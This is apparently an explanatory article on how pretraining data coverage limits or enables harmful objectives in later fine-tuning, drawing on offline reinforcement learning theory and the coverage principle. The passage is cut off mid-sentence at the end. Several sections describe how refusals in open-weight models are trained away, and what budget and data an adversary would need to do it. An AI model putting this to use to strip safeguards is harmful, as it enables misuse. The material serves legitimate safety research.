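# How pretraining data coverage limits or enables harmful objectives in later fine-tuning

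## What coverage means and why it matters for fine-tuning

Coverage is the probability that a dataset, or a model trained on it, gives to the behaviour an objective calls for. The term comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving scores. Coverage matters for language models because developers first train a model on a large body of general text, and only afterwards does someone fine-tune it, or train it further for a purpose. The general text makes some purposes easy to reach and others hard, and some people fine-tune models for harmful purposes.

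In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to improve these predictions. The developer chooses the corpus, but the objective stays the same whatever the text is about. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but isn't specialized for any particular task.

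Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies prompts with example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*). Whoever writes the examples or the scoring rule sets the objective, and the algorithm works the same way whether the rule rewards correct proofs or working malware. The developer usually runs the first rounds, to make the model helpful and have it refuse dangerous requests, but a customer or a stranger may run later ones.

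### Coverage in a fixed dataset

The exact definition of coverage comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works only from a fixed set of past records. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists healthcare and autonomous driving among the field's uses. Each record holds a state (the situation), an action and the reward that followed. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The learner has to find a policy with high expected reward from records that somebody else's policy produced.

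How well this can go depends on the overlap between the records and the policy the learner is looking for. Let d_π(s,a) be how often policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, and let μ(s,a) be how often that pair occurs in the data. The concentrability coefficient, in the form that *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives it, is the largest ratio between the two:

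$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of patients with the same infection, and its doctors chose one of four drugs for each patient. Because there is only one state, a policy that always prescribes one drug has d_π = 1 for that drug, and C is 1 divided by the drug's share of the records.

| Drug | Records | Share of records (μ) | C for always prescribing it |
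|---|---|---|---|
| W | 900 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| X | 90 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Y | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The number of records a learner needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient C. For drug Z, C is infinite, so no number of such records is enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible in this case, because offline coverage is "inherited, not constructed".

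The reward does not appear in the ratio. Suppose someone obtains the hospital's records, which also note kidney damage, and rewards kidney damage instead of recovery. The records stay the same, but the best-scoring policy changes, and so does the row of the table that matters. The records are extremely useful to a poisoner if W is the most toxic drug, but useless, through no planning by the hospital, if Z is.

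*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, by Li, Zhan and colleagues, analyses a related situation in which the learner sees the reward function only after data collection ends. It also relaxes the rule against new data by letting the learner run trials to fill the gaps in an old dataset. The number of trials needed may be proportional only to the fraction that the dataset missed. So the impossibility for drug Z applies only to a learner who can't treat more patients.

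### From hospital records to language models

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, carry the idea over to language models. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the model itself is the policy. One could instead treat every token as a separate action, but adding a token only lengthens the text, and the score often arrives at the end anyway. (A single score at the end is less informative. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that an offline learner with one score per sequence needs more data than a learner with a score at every step, and that the gap widens with length.)

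In fine-tuning, the base model plays the role that the hospital records played. Whoever fine-tunes the model picks the prompts, so the situations match and only the responses can differ. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across all responses, of the target policy's probability to the base model's. If the target always gives one particular response and the base model gives it once in 10,000 tries, the coefficient is 10,000. Informally, this is also the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model before a high reward turned up by chance.

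The analogy is imperfect because a hospital can have no records of a drug, whereas a language model normally gives any string of tokens at least a tiny probability. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish a zero probability from a very small one, and therefore asks whether a success is frequent enough to find on a feasible budget. For language models, "absent" nearly always means "too rare to find", and that threshold depends on the budget of whoever is fine-tuning the model.

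### Three questions about a missing behaviour

The claim that a model lacks a harmful capability could mean that the pretraining corpus doesn't contain the behaviour, that the model gives the behaviour too little probability to be usable, or that the model couldn't learn it quickly from new examples. Some of these can be true of a behaviour while others are false.

Clay and colleagues tried to make several models produce one exact line, the box-of-chocolates quotation from the film *Forrest Gump*. Pretraining text almost certainly contains that line many times. Yet Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, never produced it in 10,000 samples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the exact line left the rate at zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of film quotations in which the target made up a fifth of the examples. This raised the rate to 42.8%, and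 the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. Someone who measured only the original model's output would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was absent, when a modest set of examples was enough to bring it out.

Most harmful capabilities have more parts than a film line, which a model only has to recite. Qu distinguishes complete solutions from the component skills they require, and tested this distinction on synthetic tasks with three small language models. Some models could perform every component reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution for it to reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the components was enough to allow large gains. Where the components are missing, Qu expects that a model must first learn them from more basic training data. A developer can therefore search a corpus for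 complete descriptions of a dangerous procedure, find none, and still end up with a model that could learn the procedure with a small amount of fine-tuning.

### Knowledge and disposition

Here, knowledge is understanding how to do a harmful thing, and disposition is being inclined to do it. A model can have either without the other, and a single test score can fail to distinguish them.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released to the public. The released version scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored above the expert human baseline on the same questions. Refusals were not the main obstacle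 to finding errors in laboratory protocols, and on that task the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts even after training on data targeting that skill.

Coverage offers a partial explanation. A model that refuses 99 dangerous requests in 100 still complies with one, so a policy of always complying has a coverage coefficient of about 100 if any compliant answer will do. But if the answer must be a correct twenty-step procedure, and the model has an even chance of getting each step right, it gets the whole procedure right about once in a million attempts. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why it can take less training to reverse a model's inclination than to add knowledge it lacks.

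Evidence on data filtering (removing text on chosen subjects before training) roughly supports the same conclusion. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from existing studies that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, while filtering out simple propensities such as toxicity does not. They also class filtering out narrow scientific topics as less durable, so the breadth of the removed material seems to matter as well as its type.

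### Who does the fine-tuning

Someone who has only a reward signal can recognise the wanted result, perhaps with an automatic test, but cannot produce it. The result of training then depends on how often the model already succeeds. In the film-line experiment, which rewarded only the exact line, Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B's from 0.31% to 0.71%.

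A finer reward can reduce this dependence. On a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time, Clay and colleagues reached 10.2% with a pass-or-fail reward and 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps. But a second model awarded that credit by checking for five components of a known solution, so whoever built the reward already had the answer. This person is therefore less different from the next one than it first appears.

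A person with example answers does not have to wait for the model to produce the behaviour by chance, because the examples supply the missing coverage. But they are limited by the examples they can get. Examples that teach compliance are easy to write, but writing ones that teach a dangerous skill requires having that skill or another source that will provide it.

The third person downloads the weights and has a large budget. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. This person can combine rewards, examples and further pretraining without being monitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work hard enough. It is already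 fairly hard for the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to manage it, because even running and fine-tuning such a model takes substantial computing power and expertise.

Wallace and colleagues assume that this adversary has technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on the harmful subject, and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Gaps in a released model's coverage matter most to people who cannot afford to pretrain a comparable model, because anyone who can could put back whatever text the developer left out.

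### From corpus to model to behaviour

A harmful objective set at the end of this process therefore depends on the corpus, which shapes the base model and, through it, what fine-tuning can reach. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that if the corpus covers a task and the model covers the corpus, then the model covers the task, with some loss at each step. They measure how well the model covers the corpus with a quantity called the coverage profile. If the corpus does not cover the task, they see little hope that training a model to predict the corpus's next tokens will make the model cover it.

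Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on nine million text games played by a scripted player. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures, switching to another tool is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the corpus included that switch, and the base models learned to switch about as often as the scripted player did. When the player switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, reinforcement learning taught the switch in 9 of 10 runs that used small groups of attempts. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning instead made the switch less likely, because the key kept earning rewards.

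The researchers then returned to the 1-in-232 corpus with four and eight times the training budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The behaviour that had seemed absent was slow to develop. These runs included no demonstrations of the switch, which a person with example answers could have provided.

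## Offline reinforcement learning with a wrong or later-chosen reward

An offline learner has only its existing records, whereas a model that plays text games can keep producing new attempts for as long as someone pays for the computing. Early theory placed a strict condition on the records, which Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace to Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*. The condition limits the concentrability coefficient of every policy that could be run, including terrible ones. Under this condition and some assumptions about the functions the learner uses to estimate long-run reward, Chen and Jiang prove that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the largest coefficient.

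The hospital example fails this condition. Always prescribing drug W had a coefficient of 1.1, but the largest coefficient over all policies is infinite because the doctors never prescribed Z. The theory therefore gives no guarantee, even if W is by far the best drug. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) objects that, in a choice between two actions, data with many examples of the good action should be enough to find it, however few examples they contain of the bad one.

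In some tasks no dataset can meet the condition. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own endpoint. With four actions at each of ten steps, there are about a million endpoints. All but one give a reward half the time, and the remaining one gives it slightly more often. For any distribution of records over the tree, some policy has a coefficient of at least a million.

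Rashidinejad and colleagues used a much weaker condition, which limits the coefficient of only the target policy, the one the learner is meant to match. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives guarantees under both kinds of condition. The error bounds have the same form, except that the weaker condition's bound uses the target policy's coefficient instead of the worst coefficient of any policy.

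Whoever picks the reward, harmful or not, needs data covering only the behaviour they want. That behaviour doesn't have to be the best policy for the reward, because the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. For example, if the most toxic drug is Z but the doctors never prescribed it, a poisoner with the hospital's records can't discover that Z is the most toxic, but can still find the most toxic of the drugs they did prescribe. Missing data on the most harmful policy therefore limits the harm but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

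### Pessimism

The weaker condition is enough only if the learner gives less weight to estimates based on little data. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the data. The other actions yield 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these appears in the data only once and happened to yield 1, its average reward is 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average then picks this one, despite having abundant evidence for the better action.

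The pessimism principle is to rank actions by a cautious estimate of their reward, the lower end of a confidence interval. With rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm takes an action's average reward in the data and subtracts the penalty

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where N(a) is the number of records of action a, |𝒜| is the number of actions, and δ sets how much risk of error to allow. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The algorithm picks the action with the highest score. Let a* be the truly best action. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true average reward of the algorithm's choice falls short of that of a* by no more than

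$$2\sqrt{\frac{C L}{N}}$$

Here C is the coefficient of a*, N is the total number of records, and L is the logarithm that appears in the penalty. The guarantee also requires N to be at least 8C log(1/δ). The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many records. Getting the same bound for an action that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many records.

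To prove this, suppose that all the confidence intervals are correct. The chosen action's true reward is then at least its score, which is at least the score of a*, because the algorithm picked the action with the highest score. The score of a* is at most two penalties below its true reward, so the chosen action's true reward is also at most two penalties below that of a*. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about any other action, so only the coverage of a* matters. For tasks with several steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a similar square-root bound, with further factors for the number of states and the length of the task.

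### A harmful action in 10,000 records

Suppose a larger hospital has 10,000 records and two drugs. The toxic drug causes kidney damage in 60% of patients and the safe drug in 20%. A poisoner sets the reward to 1 for kidney damage and 0 otherwise, and runs the pessimistic algorithm with δ = 0.01. If the averages in the records match the true rates, the scores are as follows.

| Toxic drug's share | Its records | Its coefficient | Its penalty | Its score | Safe drug's score | Algorithm's choice |
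|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 | Toxic |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.18 | Safe |
| 0% | 0 | infinite | 1 | −1 | 0.18 | Safe |

When the toxic drug makes up 10% of the records, the guarantee limits the error to about 0.15. The two drugs differ by 0.4, so the poisoner can count on getting the toxic one. At 0.1%, the formula gives more than 1, which guarantees nothing, and the algorithm chooses the safe drug. But twenty records of the toxic drug would be enough to change that choice, and a dataset twice the size would contain about that many.

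The poisoner could also use a learner without pessimism. A learner that picks the drug with the higher average reward needs at least three cases of kidney damage among the ten patients who took the toxic drug to choose it, and the chance of that is about 99%. Pessimism protects against choosing an action whose average is high only by luck, which is a serious risk when hundreds of rare actions compete and a slight one when there are two. So a harmful action can be too rare in the data for any useful guarantee and still be easy to find for someone willing to risk a wrong choice.

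At 0% neither approach works, for a reason that applies to any algorithm. Suppose a familiar action has a reward of 0.5 in two possible worlds, and an action that nobody has recorded has a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The records are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm chooses the unrecorded action with the same probability p in both. On average, it loses 0.5(1 − p) in the first world by not always choosing that action, and 0.5p in the second by sometimes choosing it. These losses add up to 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.25 in at least one of the worlds, however many records there are of the familiar action.

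Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a version of this for rare actions too. When C is at least 2, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected loss is at least a constant times √(C/N), or at least a constant if C/N exceeds 1. Pessimism's worst-case loss is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the lowest any algorithm can achieve.

In tasks with several steps, it is harder to tell what the data lack. Suppose someone chooses between two actions twenty times, flipping a coin each time, and the state never changes. Any particular sequence of twenty choices turns up about once in a million attempts. But each action makes up half the records at each step, so a policy that follows that sequence has a concentrability coefficient of 2. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to explain why a learner that keeps track of states can evaluate a policy whose complete sequences it has never seen.

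Records of the separate steps are much less useful if the reward doesn't score each step. Ren and Xie study an objective that gives a reward only when every step succeeds, with records that show only the final outcome. They prove that the number of sequences a learner needs can double with each added step, even though the data cover every state and action the best policy uses. For twenty steps, that is again on the order of a million.

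### Data that serve any later reward

The hospital's records happened to suit some rewards and not others. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied how to gather data that suit all of them. In their set-up, an agent first explores an environment without seeing any reward. After exploration ends, the agent receives a reward function and has to compute a near-optimal policy from the data alone.

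Their algorithm explores using made-up rewards. For each state and step, it assigns a reward of 1 to reaching that state at that step and 0 to everything else, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward. This produces policies that are good at reaching that state, and the algorithm makes them act at random once they arrive. It then gathers the dataset by repeatedly drawing one policy from the full set and running it.

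Some states are almost unreachable whatever the agent does, and the algorithm can ignore them, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's reward. For all other states, Jin and colleagues prove that every policy satisfies

$$\frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

The left side is the concentrability ratio at step h, and S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the limit is 400. The data was deliberately collected to provide all-policy coverage.

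Exploring without knowing the reward takes a number of runs that grows with the square of S, the number of states, whereas learning for one reward announced in advance takes a number proportional to S. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that this extra factor of S is unavoidable in general. It can disappear when the environment has more structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of a fixed list of features. In these environments, the number of exploratory runs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, and not knowing the reward adds no essential difficulty.

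The guarantee holds for any number of rewards, and Jin and colleagues explicitly allow an adversary to design them, so the data can be used to optimize harmful rewards as well as good ones. To keep the data from supporting a harmful objective, one would have to leave out some of the states and actions it requires, and the data would then also fail to support every useful objective that requires them. How many useful objectives are lost depends on how much the good and bad policies overlap, which varies with the subject matter and which the theorem doesn't determine.

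### Agents trained on the wrong reward

At the other extreme, when the data are narrow and the reward is wrong, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward can matter surprisingly little. They replaced the true reward in standard benchmark datasets with zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative. The negated reward is about the simplest harmful objective, since maximizing it means doing the opposite of what the task's designer wanted.

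One of the tasks is hopper, in which a simulated robot should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues explain this as a product of pessimism and of how people collect data. When the robot falls, the recording ends. A pessimistic learner gives low values to whatever the data don't show, so it avoids falling in order to stay within the data, as if it had an instinct for survival. The wrong reward can then choose only among behaviours that keep the robot upright. If all of those in the data involve hopping forward, even the worst of them by the true reward is decent. (For hopper and a similar walking task, the researchers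 removed the records of the fall itself when they trained on wrong rewards, so a fall really did lead out of the data.)

Formally, they show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde{r}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_\mu}(\pi) \le 0$$

Here V with a subscript is the long-run total that policy π collects of the quantity in the subscript. The quantity r̃ is the wrong reward, and c_μ is a cost of 1 for every state and action that the data never contain. The constraint therefore keeps the policy inside the data. Their theorem concludes that the resulting policy is near-optimal for the true reward and rarely leaves the data, under these conditions:

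- The data cover the policy that is optimal for the true reward, in the single-policy sense.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, and some technical regularity conditions hold.
- The data have a "positive bias": for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that roughly solves the constrained problem is also close to optimal for the true reward.

The last condition matters most. It holds for any reward if an optimal policy generated all the data, because only optimal behaviour stays within that data. It can also hold for data from poor policies if longer recordings come from better behaviour, as in the hopper task.

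Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and CQL and IQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, uses the same type of network as language models and predicts the next action from a history and a desired total reward. The tests used 15 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, covering three simulated robots, and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

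| Data | Result of training on wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper and walker, where longer recordings go with higher scores | ATAC and PSPI generally perform well; IQL and CQL do so only sometimes |
| Walker and half-cheetah, expert recordings | All five algorithms can reach expert level |
| Hopper and walker, recordings from many different policies | Generally worse than training on the true reward |
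| Half-cheetah, non-expert recordings, all of the same length | In most cases no better than imitating the data |
| Meta-World, where failed attempts run out of time | ATAC and PSPI generally match or beat imitation |

The failures fit the explanation. One half-cheetah dataset mixes mediocre and expert recordings, with scores from 0 to nearly 100, and all of them run to full length. An agent can therefore stay within the data and still perform badly, and performance fell as the reward moved further from the true one. Li and colleagues conclude that broad data raise the best performance a correct reward can reach but can make the agent more sensitive to a bad reward. Reward-free exploration is the extreme case, since it collects data broad enough for any reward.

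In a further experiment, which resembles data filtering, the researchers deleted every record that incurred a safety cost from a safety benchmark's datasets and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task, which had the full data and knew the cost target. They mostly incurred low costs, except on one group of tasks that were also hard for other methods. The researchers call these results preliminary, but a corollary of their theorem supports them. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within those states, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward.

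This is probably the strongest theoretical case for removing harmful material from training data. But Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased against what the user wants, and then even the right reward fails to produce the right behaviour.

### What fails to transfer to language models

The theorem's constraint keeps a policy away from anything that has zero probability in the data. If the base model is treated as the dataset, as in the coverage coefficient for language models, almost no response has zero probability, so the constraint rules out almost nothing. If the corpus is the dataset, the constraint is far too strict, because most long sentences that a model writes appear nowhere in its corpus. A model that satisfied it could only repeat text from the corpus.

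Pretraining is also not pessimistic, because predicting the next token of human text is closer to behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions without regard to reward. In a small grid world that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, the cloned agent fails where the pessimistic one succeeds, because copying a recorded step can still lead somewhere the records don't cover. Of the five algorithms, the decision transformer most resembles a language model, and its results were mostly insensitive to the reward. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it doesn't explicitly maximise reward, so the result is no reassurance about fine-tuning algorithms that do.

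Fine-tuning can include something like pessimism. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities, and Li and colleagues count penalties of this general type as a form of pessimism. But whoever runs the fine-tuning algorithm sets the penalty's strength, so a person with a harmful objective can set it to zero. That person can also let the model generate fresh responses and score them, or add new examples. Either step breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed dataset.

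Even a strictly pessimistic language model would be trained on the wrong kind of data. General text comes from millions of writers with all sorts of aims, so it resembles the recordings from many different policies much more than an expert's. It also lacks the link between length and quality, because a document doesn't end when its author gives dangerous advice. A narrower corpus might have a positive bias, but there is no reason to expect one from the open web.

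Generalisation also weakens the two-worlds argument, which assumes that the unrecorded action could have any reward, regardless of the rewards of the recorded actions. Suppose that a hospital has given two drugs separately but never together, and that their effects on the kidneys add up. A learner can then use the records to predict the damage from the combination, even though its coefficient is infinite. If the drugs might interact, both worlds are possible again, and the records can't distinguish them. How much a missing behaviour matters therefore depends on whether what the learner has already learned narrows down what that behaviour would do.

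Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes data whose features span every direction, as the two separate drugs do in the example. In supervised learning, such data and a model able to represent the right answer are enough to learn from a reasonable number of examples. But Che cites a proof that offline reinforcement learning under the same conditions can require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of steps, because errors in estimating later rewards feed into the estimates for earlier ones. Extrapolation that works for a single choice can therefore fail over a long plan.

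Robots trained by offline reinforcement learning have also generalised less well than language models. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) write in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained purely offline often fail to generalise to states outside their data, which makes further training with new interaction essential. Language models routinely answer questions that nobody has asked before, so a gap in their corpus is weaker evidence that they lack an ability than a drug missing from the hospital's records was for the policy trained on them.

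## What next-token training passes from the corpus to the model

Chen and colleagues studied when pretraining leaves enough probability on a task's good responses for later fine-tuning to succeed. Their results give reason to expect success on tasks that the corpus covers well, including harmful ones, but much less reason to expect it on tasks that the corpus covers rarely or not at all.

Chen and colleagues treat each training example as a prompt x with a response y drawn from a data distribution π_D, which stands for whatever process produced the corpus. Training picks the model π̂ that gives the examples the highest total log-probability. Real pretraining text isn't divided into prompts and responses, so this set-up is closer to supervised fine-tuning, but they expect the insights to carry over to pretraining.

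### The coverage profile

Because the coverage coefficient is a largest ratio, a single neglected response can make it enormous, even if the target hardly ever gives that response. The coverage profile is instead the share of the target's responses for which the ratio of the target's probability to the model's is at least N:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

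Here μ is the distribution of prompts, and lower values mean better coverage. Suppose there is one prompt, and the target gives four responses.

| Response | Target's probability | Model's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| C | 15% | 1% | 15 |
| D | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |

The coverage coefficient is 500. The coverage profile is 50% at N = 2, 20% at N = 10, 5% at N = 100 and zero at N = 1,000.

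The profile matters for Best-of-N, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives a response M times less often than the target does, M draws from the model contain it about as often as one draw from the target. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, 2M log(1/ε) draws bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of the target's, for any reward between 0 and 1. In the example, 922 draws bring it within 0.06 of the target's.

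They also prove a converse. For any model, target and N, there is a reward on which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. To construct it, they reward only the responses that the model makes at least 2N times less likely than the target does. With N = 50 in the example, only D earns a reward. The average reward is then 0.05 for the target and about 0.005 for the best of 50 draws.

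This reward is designed to target the model's gaps, and the same model could do well on many other rewards. Poor coverage therefore hinders a harmful objective only if the objective needs the poorly covered responses.

Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't fine-tuning. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which best-of-N performance strongly predicted how well a model would do after reinforcement learning. They add that nobody yet knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning itself to succeed.

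### Why a low loss guarantees little

Developers usually judge pretraining by the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the actual text. Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π_D/π̂). The coverage profile is how often the same quantity reaches log N. A low average limits how often large values can occur, which leads to the bound

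$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

for N above e, about 2.7, with natural logarithms. If the divergence is 0.5, the model makes at most 8.5% of the corpus's responses a thousand times too rare.

The bound becomes useless for long responses because a response's divergence is a sum over its tokens. An excess of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens. At N = 1,000 the bound is then 1.7, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would require an N of about 10⁴⁴. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so no better general formula based on the divergence alone is available.

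In practice, coverage can be much better than the bound suggests. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers, the networks behind most language models, to find paths through layered graphs. The prompt lists the connections, and the model must write a path from start to finish, avoiding dead ends. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the intermediate layers had a fork, and the right choices followed a rule too hard for the model to learn from its training data. In the last 1%, the training example showed one of 16 valid paths, chosen at random.

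The researchers repeated this with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. After training, the divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage profile at N = 16 stayed the same. Every fork that the model can't resolve adds to the divergence, so longer graphs add more. The profile only records whether the model neglects a response, so the hard graphs can add no more than their 5% share at any length.

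### Coverage generalises faster than the loss

The main theorem explains why this result was not a fluke. For N of at least 8 and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{A}{\log N} + B$$

where

$$A = \inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\log K(\varepsilon)}{n}\right), \qquad B = \frac{\log(1/\delta) + \log K(c\log N)}{n}$$

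The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", c is another constant, and Π is the set of models that training can choose from. The covering number K(α) measures how varied Π is. It is the number of reference models needed so that every model in Π has log-probabilities within α of one reference model's on every response.

The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows and is smaller for larger N, so training eliminates severe neglect sooner than mild neglect. Unlike the corresponding bounds on the divergence, this term does not include length as a separate factor, although the covering number can still grow with length. The second term allows for responses so rare that n examples may not include them.

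The proof relies on the logarithm in the training objective. Suppose a model gives a sizeable share of the corpus's responses probabilities that are at least N times too low. These responses will make up roughly the same share of the training examples, and each one lowers the model's total log-probability by about log N compared with the true distribution. The model can't make up much of this loss on the other examples, because no model beats the true distribution by a large margin except by luck. It therefore scores worse than the true distribution, so training does not produce it.

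This assumes that Π contains the true distribution and that training finds the highest-scoring model, neither of which holds exactly in practice. Chen and colleagues also analysed stochastic gradient descent, a basic method that adjusts the model a little after each example. In a simplified family of models, they found that coverage can again get worse in proportion to response length, and that rescaling the updates removes the problem. They suspect that the popular Adam method, which does something similar, has the same advantage, but they haven't proved it.

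### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

In another graph experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and one of two opposite rules determined which path was correct. The applicable rule could be calculated from the node numbers, but the calculation was too hard for the model. Chen and colleagues first pretrained a model on equal shares of graphs that followed one rule, graphs that followed the other, and graphs whose answers were random valid paths. They then fine-tuned it on data in which 90% of the graphs followed one rule and 10% followed the other.

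The divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then worsened as the model came to favour the common rule. This can happen when a model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, because it has to use the same mixture of rules for both.

| Mixture of rules | KL divergence | Cov_4 | Success within 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 95.7% |

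A model that matches the data's proportions has half the divergence, but eight draws from it fail on 43% of the graphs with the rarer rule. The model with the higher loss would be better for a task consisting only of those graphs.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes supervised fine-tuning to reduce this effect by skipping the examples whose loss has already fallen the most since the start of training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the share of problems that OLMo-3 7B solved at least once in 16 tries by up to 16.8 percentage points in coding and 3.1 in mathematics. Several of the gains were around 3 or 4 points, and one mathematics benchmark barely changed.

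Coverage that a model loses in fine-tuning may also be recoverable. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) traces such losses to "forks in the road", points where the training data could validly continue in several ways with no visible reason for the one chosen. More varied data and different response openings reduced the losses, which suggests that the model had kept the other continuations. So if a harmful behaviour fades during fine-tuning, developers can't assume that the model has lost it.

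### From the corpus to a task

The results so far concern how well the model covers the corpus. To get from there to a task, Chen and colleagues use the fact that probability ratios multiply. If a target policy π_T makes a response 10 times likelier than the corpus does, and the corpus makes it 100 times likelier than the model does, the ratio between target and model is 1,000. This leads to the rule

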